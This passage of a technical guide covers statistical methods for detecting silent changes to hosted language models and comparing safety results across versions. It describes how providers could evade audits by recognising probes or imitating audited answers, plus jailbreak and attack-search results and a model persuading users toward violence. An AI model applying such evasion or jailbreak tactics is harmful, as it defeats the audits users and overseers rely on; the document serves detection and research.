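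The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, listing a redirect on 29 January 2026 from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The other seven lack direct confirmation. Most of the candidate endpoints were among the cheapest for their model or host, so eight in 53 is not an estimate of how often expensive frontier models change.

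### Log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer, so a single request reveals much more than one sampled word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and save the 5 to 20 log-probabilities that come back.

The numbers vary a little even when the model has not changed, so the researchers repeat the request and average the values for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute gap between the old and new means:

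*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*a*<sub>*i*</sub>(old) − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(new)|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the mean log-probability of token *i*. A permutation test then gives the *p*-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

This method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It also detected the removal of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing performed as well only when half the weights were removed. The method did much worse on fine-tuning with LoRA, a common way of training adapters, because one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

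Few endpoints return the necessary log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 164 (23 per cent) did. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

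Tracking of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, found no changes. It ended in December 2025, so it can't explain why that snapshot produced scores of exactly zero the following June. A log-probability record covering both months would have been strong evidence for or against a silent update.

### Tests against downloaded weights

A researcher who has an open model's weights can run a trusted copy and generate as many reference answers as they like. In their rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the hosted model once and to their trusted copy 100 times. They score each answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then find where the hosted answer falls among the 100 local ones. A hosted answer that scores higher than 37 of the local answers has a rank of 0.37.

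If the hosted model is the same as the trusted copy, every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A cluster of ranks at one end suggests that the hosted model's answers are unusually likely or unlikely under the trusted copy. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test detected hidden jailbreak prompts and most full substitutions well, but none of the methods they tried could reliably detect 8-bit quantization of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. Unlike their test, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged a copy of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The API had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the strings no longer matched. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the copy in 21 per cent of trials.

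| Method | Access it needs | Answers per check |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 |
| Finite-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text | 250, each very short |
| B3IT | Text at a temperature near zero | 15, each one token |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10, each one token |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, plus the model's weights | 100, plus 10,000 generated locally |

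### A year of daily checks

A monitor that runs one test a day at α = 0.05 would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues describe for repeated tests, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 per cent, the daily threshold has to be 0.05/365, or about 0.00014.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds a border input that an endpoint answers with either "Sun" or "Moon". In the 50 baseline answers, one word appears 26 times and the other 24 times. Each day the researcher sends the prompt *n* times and raises an alarm if all the answers are the same. If the endpoint still gives each word half the time, the chance of a false alarm each day is 2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>.

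| Answers per day | Chance of a false alarm per day | Expected false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 91 |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.71 |
| 14 | 0.012% | 0.045 |

Fourteen requests a day, or 5,110 a year, are enough to meet the corrected threshold. Checking in two stages reduces the total to about 2,940 a year. The researcher sends eight requests a day and, if all the answers match, immediately sends eight more. An alarm requires both batches to be unanimous, which happens by chance on one day in 16,384, or 0.022 times a year.

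An update that leaves only "Sun" triggers an alarm on the first day under either plan. A partial change is harder to detect. If the split moves to 80:20, all fourteen answers will match on only 4.4 per cent of days, so the alarm will take about three weeks on average. To detect such changes, a researcher could instead compare each week's answers with the baseline. A week with 78 "Suns" and 20 "Moons" gives a *p*-value of about 0.0005, which is below the weekly threshold of 0.05/52.

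The false alarm figures depend on the split being even. If it was always 70:30, fourteen matching answers will occur about 2.5 times a year instead of once in 22 years. Fifty answers are too few to measure the split precisely, so it is worth collecting a few hundred before setting the threshold. False alarms also increase with the number of endpoints. Even with even splits, someone monitoring 100 endpoints, with 14 answers a day from each, should expect between four and five false alarms a year.

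An alarm means that something changed, but a separate comparison is needed to tell whether the change was large or harmful. The researcher should first repeat the test and check the changelog. It also helps to run the same software on a second model that should not have changed. If both models set off alarms, the fault is probably in the researcher's own setup.

### Serving noise and mixed traffic

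The calculation above also assumes that each answer is independent and that an unchanged endpoint keeps the same probabilities. Neither assumption holds for real services. Rounding differs between processors, and the number of requests a server handles together can also slightly alter the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of GPT-4.1 fluctuate for two weeks with no lasting change.

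For this reason, their monitor used a custom rule instead of textbook thresholds. It compared one day's hourly readings with the next day's and reported a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms. This rule should produce few false alarms, but it probably missed some smaller changes. Calculating how many would require knowing what changes the providers made.

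Many providers also spread requests for one model over several configurations, as the changing system_fingerprint codes suggest. A baseline from a single quiet hour may cover only some of them. If the others give slightly different answers, a test at a busy hour will show a change even though the provider has deployed nothing new. Collecting the baseline at different hours over a week reduces this problem.

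Sometimes only part of the traffic goes to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution", as opposed to full substitution, and notes that it can result from a mistake as well as from cost-cutting or deception. In one accidental case, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to the B3IT paper by Chauvin and colleagues. At that peak rate, if the faulty requests were random, three daily probes would have missed the bugs on 59 per cent of days.

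A researcher with samples from both models can estimate the share of diverted traffic. Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 60 per cent of answers and the substitute in 20 per cent. An endpoint that picks it in 50 per cent is probably sending (60 − 50)/(60 − 20), or a quarter, of the requests to the substitute. Miao and colleagues do the same with all the answers to all five questions, choosing the model and share that best explain the counts. The estimate applies only to the test traffic, which a dishonest provider may treat differently.

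### Providers that recognise the probes

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a provider could hide a model substitution. It could send recognised test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, or use the cheaper model for only a random share of answers. In their experiments, when 20 per cent of answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the detection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5 per cent, no better than its false alarm rate.

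Other checks were no better at detecting quantization. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were too close to help, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scoring 77.8. Setting the temperature to zero and looking for identical text gave false alarms, since none of 100 answers from various hosts exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

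Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was reliable against a determined provider. Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but a provider can stop returning them. B3IT and the finite-choice questions came later and detect smaller changes or cost less, so the paper's results understate what text-only tests can now do. The paper's argument about recognisable prompts still holds because it doesn't depend on how sensitive the test is. Attestation avoids the problem but needs the provider's cooperation.

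A provider could easily recognise some probes, such as the letter "x" arriving every hour or five questions printed in a paper. Zhu and colleagues used prompts from real conversations, which look like normal traffic. *KBF* (2026) instead generates new questions at the edge of what a model knows, where the model tends to repeat characteristic mistakes. In a trial on 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejected none of 16 unchanged endpoints. With only 16 controls, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 17 per cent.

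A sensible compromise is to keep both a public and a private set of probes. Other people can use the public set to repeat the test and compare results across endpoints. The private set is harder for a provider to prepare for, and if an endpoint passes the public test but repeatedly fails the private one, the provider may be treating known probes differently. Border inputs suit the private set because each researcher can find their own by random search. Publishing a hash of the private file at the start and releasing the file later proves that the researcher did not choose the probes after seeing the results. New probes need their own baseline, so the researcher has to add them before retiring the old ones.

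Keeping probes private does not prevent every form of evasion. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites GhostPrint, a project that fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the answers that such audits look for.

### Honest changes to coding services

A test can correctly detect a change in a service's behavior and still lead to a false accusation that the provider switched models. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that sell AI coding agents, which read, edit and run code for their users. The provider may switch reasoning on or off, add a system prompt or change the sampling settings while keeping the same model. Most tests take their baseline from one configuration and treat any difference from it as evidence of another model.

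The researchers set up honest services running the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. When they turned reasoning off, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test rejected the service every time. KBF, which its designers built to tolerate changes in settings, wrongly rejected one of the reasoning configurations in 67.5 per cent of audits.

With the researchers' own measurements and a single baseline, collecting more data raised the false accusation rate across three open models, from 23.7 per cent with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0 per cent with four. A good test should behave this way, because the answers really had changed and more data made the change easier to detect. The mistake was to treat "the answers have the same distribution" as equivalent to "the model is the same".

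CertClaim replaces the single baseline with a list of every configuration the provider is allowed to use. The auditor runs the claimed model in each configuration, compares the service with the results, and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration matches all the evidence. For example, the auditor rejects the claim if the way the service works matches the model with reasoning on, but its answers to separate probes match the model only with reasoning off.

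Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 settings covering eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In every setting, it kept false accusations within the 5 per cent target, allowing for sampling error. Its average AUROC was 0.992, while no earlier method averaged above 0.77. It was weakest on models made by merging the claimed model with a close relative, where its AUROC was 0.877. The guarantee also depends on the list of configurations, which Lu and colleagues built from public documentation. An honest provider using an unlisted configuration could still fail the test.

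Whether the older tests were wrong depends on the claim being tested. A new reasoning mode may matter to a claim about refusals but not to one about the weights, so the auditor should decide which changes matter before choosing the baseline.

### Endpoints that allow less access

The most sensitive tests depend on features that developers can remove. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token log-probability requests there, though not on OpenAI's own API. GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, does not return log-probabilities. It also rejects custom temperatures, which rules out B3IT in its normal form.

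Reasoning models create another difficulty because the first token they generate belongs to their reasoning, which the provider may hide. For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues could not use B3IT on Amazon's copies of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, even though both models have open weights. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off.

Outsiders can still compare GPT-6 Astra's text from two dates, using finite-choice questions or Model Equality Testing at the default settings. This will probably cost more, because even a one-word answer may involve reasoning that OpenAI charges for. They also have to use the default temperature. If OpenAI changed it without notice, the answers could shift as they would with new weights, and outsiders could not distinguish the two causes from text alone.

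## Comparing versions and measuring what changed

After a monitoring test signals a possible change, a researcher can find out what changed by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the scores. The result can depend on which tasks the researcher chooses, and a difference in scores may come from something other than the model.

### The first drift study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. OpenAI offered both snapshots of each model through its API, so the researchers knew which version they were testing.

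| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 500 prime-number questions | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Direct answers to 100 sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Direct answers when a jailbreak prompt was added | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Solutions to 50 coding problems that ran as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

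Scores on the visual puzzles rose by about two points for both models. The prime-number result got the most attention. The researchers asked questions such as whether 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step. In March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, and its answers averaged 821 characters. In June they averaged 3.8, because it usually just wrote "No".

The coding result came about because the June models put formatting marks around their code, and the website that judged the solutions rejected anything that was not pure code. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the marks and found that GPT-4's score rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June.

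Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. GPT-3.5 answered 2 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 8 in June. If the two sets of answers are independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.10.

### Behaviour and capability

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Most of the 95-point fall came from a change in the model's usual guess.

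Their broader objection was that many readers mistook the behaviour Chen and colleagues had measured for capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models get most of their capabilities from pretraining, which developers rarely repeat, but the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change behaviour every few months. A model can therefore fail on an old prompt without having lost the ability to do the task.

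When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test in their revision, GPT-4's accuracy was 84 per cent in March and 51 per cent in June. The June figure supports the objection, since a model that calls nearly everything composite gets about half of an even mix right. The March figure seems to contradict it, because if GPT-4 still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, so it can't have been calling everything prime.

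The two teams probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5 per cent of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 pass that filter. The revised paper included easier ones, such as 4323, which is divisible by 3. On composites drawn at random from that range, a model could get 67 per cent right by calling a number composite if its last digit is even or 5, and prime otherwise. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the same method would score 84 per cent, as GPT-4 did in March. The revision therefore shows that GPT-4's accuracy fell on the mixed test, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had ever been good at testing for primes.

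In a more informative task from the revision, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the March version of GPT-4 from 27 to 83.6 per cent, but the June version only from 32 to 35.2 per cent. This fits the researchers' explanation that the June version followed instructions less well.

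In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence that the model had lost capabilities, and said that slightly different prompts would bring them out. Their reading of the evidence was better, but users whose software relied on the old prompts did have a problem. Willison (2023) thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

When researchers compare safety results across versions, one fixed prompt can be a fair test of behaviour, such as how often a model refuses. A claim that a new version is worse at designing proteins or finding software flaws is about capability. The new version may just be refusing or answering too briefly, so the evaluator has to try other prompts before concluding that it has lost the skill.

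### Refusals and safety since 2025

Later researchers have tracked refusals more often. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that tests models every two weeks. It asks them to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, grouped into 52 categories. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent across models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

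The system also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 refused much more text about Israel in August 2025, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills at about the same time. Dai and colleagues rightly offer these findings as starting points for investigation, since checking 52 categories every two weeks will turn up some changes that coincide with the news.

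A larger change appeared between releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether the releases of 25 March, 6 May and 17 June 2025 would try to persuade a simulated user of harmful ideas, such as committing violence. The May release tried very often on the most extreme topics, and the researchers reported this to Google. In the June release, the attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower in some categories, including physical violence. The researchers partly credit their report for the drop, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that. By late May, Google had redirected the March name to the May release on the Gemini API, so a customer who requested the March preview would have got the version that behaved worst.

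Other studies compare one generation of models with the next. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated how harmful the answers were. Harmful answers became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both newer models refused less. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time with text and 6.7 per cent with images, compared with 26.2 and 27.4 per cent for GPT-5, but it summarises the change as a rise of 8 per cent overall, with a fall for text. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12 between the two phases.

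On a different test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the opposite for Claude and GPT models, whose violations fell steadily with release date, while results for Gemini and Qwen were uneven. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On one test of hateful content, the rate of refusing harmless requests rose only from 6.62 to 8.61 per cent, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 per cent. These results can all be right, because a model can become safer on one kind of request and less safe on another. None supports the general claim that new versions are safer or more dangerous.

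Using the same prompts for every version keeps the test constant, but prompts that researchers found by attacking the old model will make its successor look safer than it is. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a search program to find new attacks on each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent on Gemma 4. The researchers call this pattern directional because they ran only three searches per model. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time. A good comparison therefore uses the old attacks and also searches for new ones with the same effort on each version.

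Repeated runs of an unchanged model show how much of a difference is noise. In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on 2.8 per cent (March) or 7.0 per cent (June). *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) shows why such a control is needed. Changing the date in the system prompt to another plausible one altered 10 to 14 per cent of two reasoning models' decisions to answer or refuse safe requests, but 8 to 9 per cent also changed when the researchers kept the date and only processed the requests in a different order.

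*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes all the drift studies it reviews, including those by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues, for not stating their resolution, the smallest change they could reliably detect. Readers can often estimate it. For example, with 100 questions per version and answer rates near 5 per cent, two versions must differ by about six percentage points to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

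### GPT-5.6 in August 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. On 6 August it put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, tells them apart by adding "July" or "August".

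The API apparently offered both the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 6 August, OpenAI pointed chat-latest to the newest model for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, the August Sol, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for production use. It also wrote in the card that the updates did not replace the earlier models, so gpt-5.6-sol probably still led to the July version.

The card includes scores on difficult prompts based on real ChatGPT conversations. Each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's content policy, measured without the filters that ChatGPT adds. For gore, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604 at launch, 0.797 after an update in May and 0.827 after another in June, all under the same product name. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765 and Luna scored 0.865.

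OpenAI wrote that Sol's scores did not differ significantly from those of the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, except on gore and sexual content. For Luna, the only exception was gore. The card doesn't give the number of prompts behind these scores or name the significance test, so an outsider can only calculate whether the differences would be significant at various assumed sample sizes.

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the two scores, *p* their average and *n* the number of prompts given to each model. If the prompts are independent, the test statistic is

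*z* = (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A *z* value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. For the fall from 0.827 to 0.765, the pooled proportion *p* is 0.796. With 500 prompts, the denominator is 0.0255 and *z* is −2.4, so the fall is significant. With 200 prompts, the denominator is 0.0403 and *z* is −1.5, which is not significant. Both sample sizes in the table are assumptions.

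| Change in gore score | Difference | *z* if *n* = 200 | *z* if *n* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, launch to May | +0.193 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May to June | +0.030 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | −0.062 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) to GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | +0.038 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The improvement in May is convincing at either sample size, but the improvement in June isn't convincing at either. The fall with Sol would need about 325 prompts per model to be significant, and the rise with Luna would need about 690. OpenAI listed both as exceptions, so it may have used more than 690 prompts, a looser threshold (as it did for another analysis in July), or a more sensitive test.

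Some categories seem to have far fewer prompts. All six extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, since 0.943 is 50 out of 53, 0.925 is 49 and 0.906 is 48. If the set does contain 53 prompts, the fall from 0.943 in June to 0.906 for the August Sol is a difference of two prompts.

Both models presumably answered the same prompts, so McNemar's test can be used as a more sensitive comparison. It ignores the prompts on which the two versions got the same result. If *b* prompts went from pass to fail and *c* went from fail to pass, then *z* = (*c* − *b*)/√(*b* + *c*). Suppose the new version passed 12 fewer of 200 prompts than the old one. If 15 prompts got worse and 3 got better, *z* is −2.8 and the fall is significant, but if 32 got worse and 20 got better, *z* is −1.7 and it is not. The overall scores would be the same in both cases. Publishing *b* and *c* for each category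 would let outsiders check OpenAI's conclusions without seeing the prompts.

Testing more categories also raises the chance of a false positive. The content table has eight, so even if nothing had changed, there would be a 34 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 per cent level, assuming the categories are independent. With a Bonferroni correction, the gore result for Sol would need about 630 prompts to reach significance in the simple test above.

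OpenAI also reported a significant fall in scores on long simulated conversations about self-harm, from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for the August Sol. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

### July and August side by side

The gore scores cannot show how the August Sol differs from the July one, because the table has no column for July. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives six scores for both versions.

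| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out a protein that binds to its target, within four attempts | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA that beats a freely available design tool | 13.7% | 12.55% |
| Safe answers to severe biological requests | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Safe answers to dual-use biological requests | 0.911 | 0.945 |
| Safe answers to cybersecurity requests from real use | 0.981 | 0.999 |
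| Safe answers to synthetic cybersecurity requests | 0.998 | 0.982 |

The first two tests measure capability, and the others measure which requests the model complies with. OpenAI reports using 550 tasks for the DNA test, so the difference of 1.15 points gives a *z* of about −0.6, well within chance. The protein test covers 492 sites on 43 proteins. If each site counts as one independent task, *z* is about −1.5, and it would be closer to zero if tasks on the same protein tend to succeed or fail together. These scores are not good evidence that the August version was less capable. Both versions also scored far below OpenAI's warning levels of 30 per cent for proteins and 90 per cent for DNA.

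The two cybersecurity scores moved in opposite directions, which an average would have hidden. OpenAI described the biological refusals as on par with July's, but without sample sizes, outsiders can't check whether the rise from 0.911 to 0.945 is more than noise.

The card offers no direct comparison for other capabilities. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity capability tests on near-final checkpoints of the August models, and said it then added no training designed to improve those skills. It did not run its AI self-improvement tests on the August models, because Sol had performed much like the July version on several general tests.

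Scores in the July card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), may not be comparable with those in the August card, so they cannot reliably fill the gaps. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on doctors' use of chatbots, Sol scored 60.5 in the July card and 54.0 in the August card. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to match how most people use ChatGPT, and compared the health scores with those of its fast Instant models. If it also used the lowest setting for the health tests, reasoning effort could account for the whole difference. Changes to the weights may also have affected the score, but the two scores are not enough to establish this.

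### Separating the causes

A difference between two scores can come from new weights, but it can also come from a new system prompt, a fault in the serving infrastructure, a new grading method or a new test, none of which requires a new model. Incidents in 2025 and 2026 show how large these other effects can be.

xAI's Grok changed drastically twice in 2025 because of its instructions. In May, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts. In July the bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot, which had been active for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. A researcher who tested the same model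 through the API, without those instructions, could have missed both problems.

Infrastructure faults tend to be patchier. In September 2025 Anthropic traced that year's decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler error that could exclude the most likely next token. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the decline. The routing bug affected users unevenly, because once a user's request went to the wrong kind of server, their later requests were likely to go there too. One researcher could therefore have measured a serious decline while another, testing at the same time, found none.

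In September 2026, an image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna lowered results on visual tasks, including computer use, until OpenAI fixed it after three days. A higher image score in October than during the fault would therefore not show that OpenAI had trained a better model. Text-only scores from those days are probably still usable.

A new grading method can change a result even when the answers are the same. The researchers who studied Gemma at first counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. When they counted only answers with harmful content, the old measure turned out to have overstated success by a factor of 2 to 3 for attacks used on the model the program had found them for, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks carried over from another generation.

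Changes to a test can be easy to miss when the label stays the same. In July OpenAI merged its "harassment" category into "hate", so "hate" scores from before and after the merger are not comparable. It also renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test, so scores under the two names are comparable. In the August card, GPT-5.5 passed 92.3 per cent of the simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 83.3 per cent, but Sol's result covers only 12 of the 13 scenarios. On those 12, GPT-5.5 passed 11 and Sol passed 10.

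To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on the same test before releasing it, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had both models write the last reply again. Because both sets of replies went through the same process, any errors it introduced should largely cancel out. From the results, OpenAI predicted that replies breaking the rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent, and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. Outsiders can copy the design with a public set of conversations, though these won't represent ChatGPT's real traffic as well.

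A control model helps outsiders rule out faults in their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-4o as a control when they compared results from August and October 2025. Its scores through the API stayed about the same, while the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest reversed on the same prompts. A change in the grader or the test software would probably have affected both models, so the cause was more likely something behind the GPT-5 alias. The control cannot show whether that was the weights, the prompt or a fault.

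A researcher with good records can work through the causes in order:

1. Grade the saved answers from the old test again with the current grader. Any change in the score comes from the grading.
2. Run the current test on the old snapshot, if it is still available. A further change comes from the test or from the old snapshot's serving configuration.
3. Run the current test on the new version, and on a control model that should not have changed.
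4. Repeat the test on other days and from another account. A difference that comes and goes suggests a fault or a partial rollout.
5. Check the developer's release notes and any published prompts. If the API allows it, run the same snapshot with the old and new prompts.
6. Attribute the remaining difference to new weights only if the developer confirms that they changed. Otherwise, write "weights or serving configuration".

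Suppose a model refused 80 per cent of dangerous requests in spring, and its successor refuses 62 per cent in autumn. The current grader counts only 76 per cent of the spring answers as refusals, so the change of grader accounts for 4 of the 18 points. The old snapshot scores 73 per cent on the autumn test, so the test or the snapshot's serving configuration accounts for another 3. The remaining 11 points are the difference between the two versions as customers now reach them. With 500 requests per run, the 11-point difference is significant (*z* is about −3.7), but the researcher can't rule out chance for the 3-point and 4-point differences without comparing results request by request.

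## Finding which safety commitments apply to a release

Once a researcher has measured a change between two versions, the next step is to find out whether the change obliged the developer to do anything. Developers have made safety commitments in pledges to governments and in their own frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union add more. One update can trigger a duty under one text and none under another, so it helps to ask the same questions of each:

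1. Whom does it bind? A pledge covers only the companies that signed it, and a law may cover only developers above a certain size.
2. What unit does it cover? A duty can attach to a model, a family of models, a deployment or a whole company.
3. What triggers it? The event may be a new model, a modified one or a date on the calendar.
4. What does the developer have to publish, or send to a regulator, and by when?

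The version of the text in force on the day of the release applies, so the record should also include that version's date.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that AI regulation assumes stable references to models, which nobody has built. That is broadly right, although some regulatory texts do cover modified versions. The weakness of those texts is that they mostly let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to count as a modified version.

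### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous behaviour, and to publish a report on every significant new public release. These promises covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

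That scope is hard to apply to a release in 2026. If the frontier means the best models of July 2023, almost every current flagship model is above it. If the frontier moves with each release, the promise covers only models that beat everything already on the market, which excludes most fine-tuned updates. The named examples support the first reading. A developer could also argue that newer laws have replaced at least part of the commitments.

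Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models or systems before deploying them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. "Frontier" here means matching or exceeding the most advanced models. Because the commitments cover systems as well as models, a company could need to do an assessment when it adds a tool or weakens a filter, even if the weights stay the same. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, with exceptions for commercial secrets and for information that would increase risk, but they did not promise a public report on each release.

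The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it.

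The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

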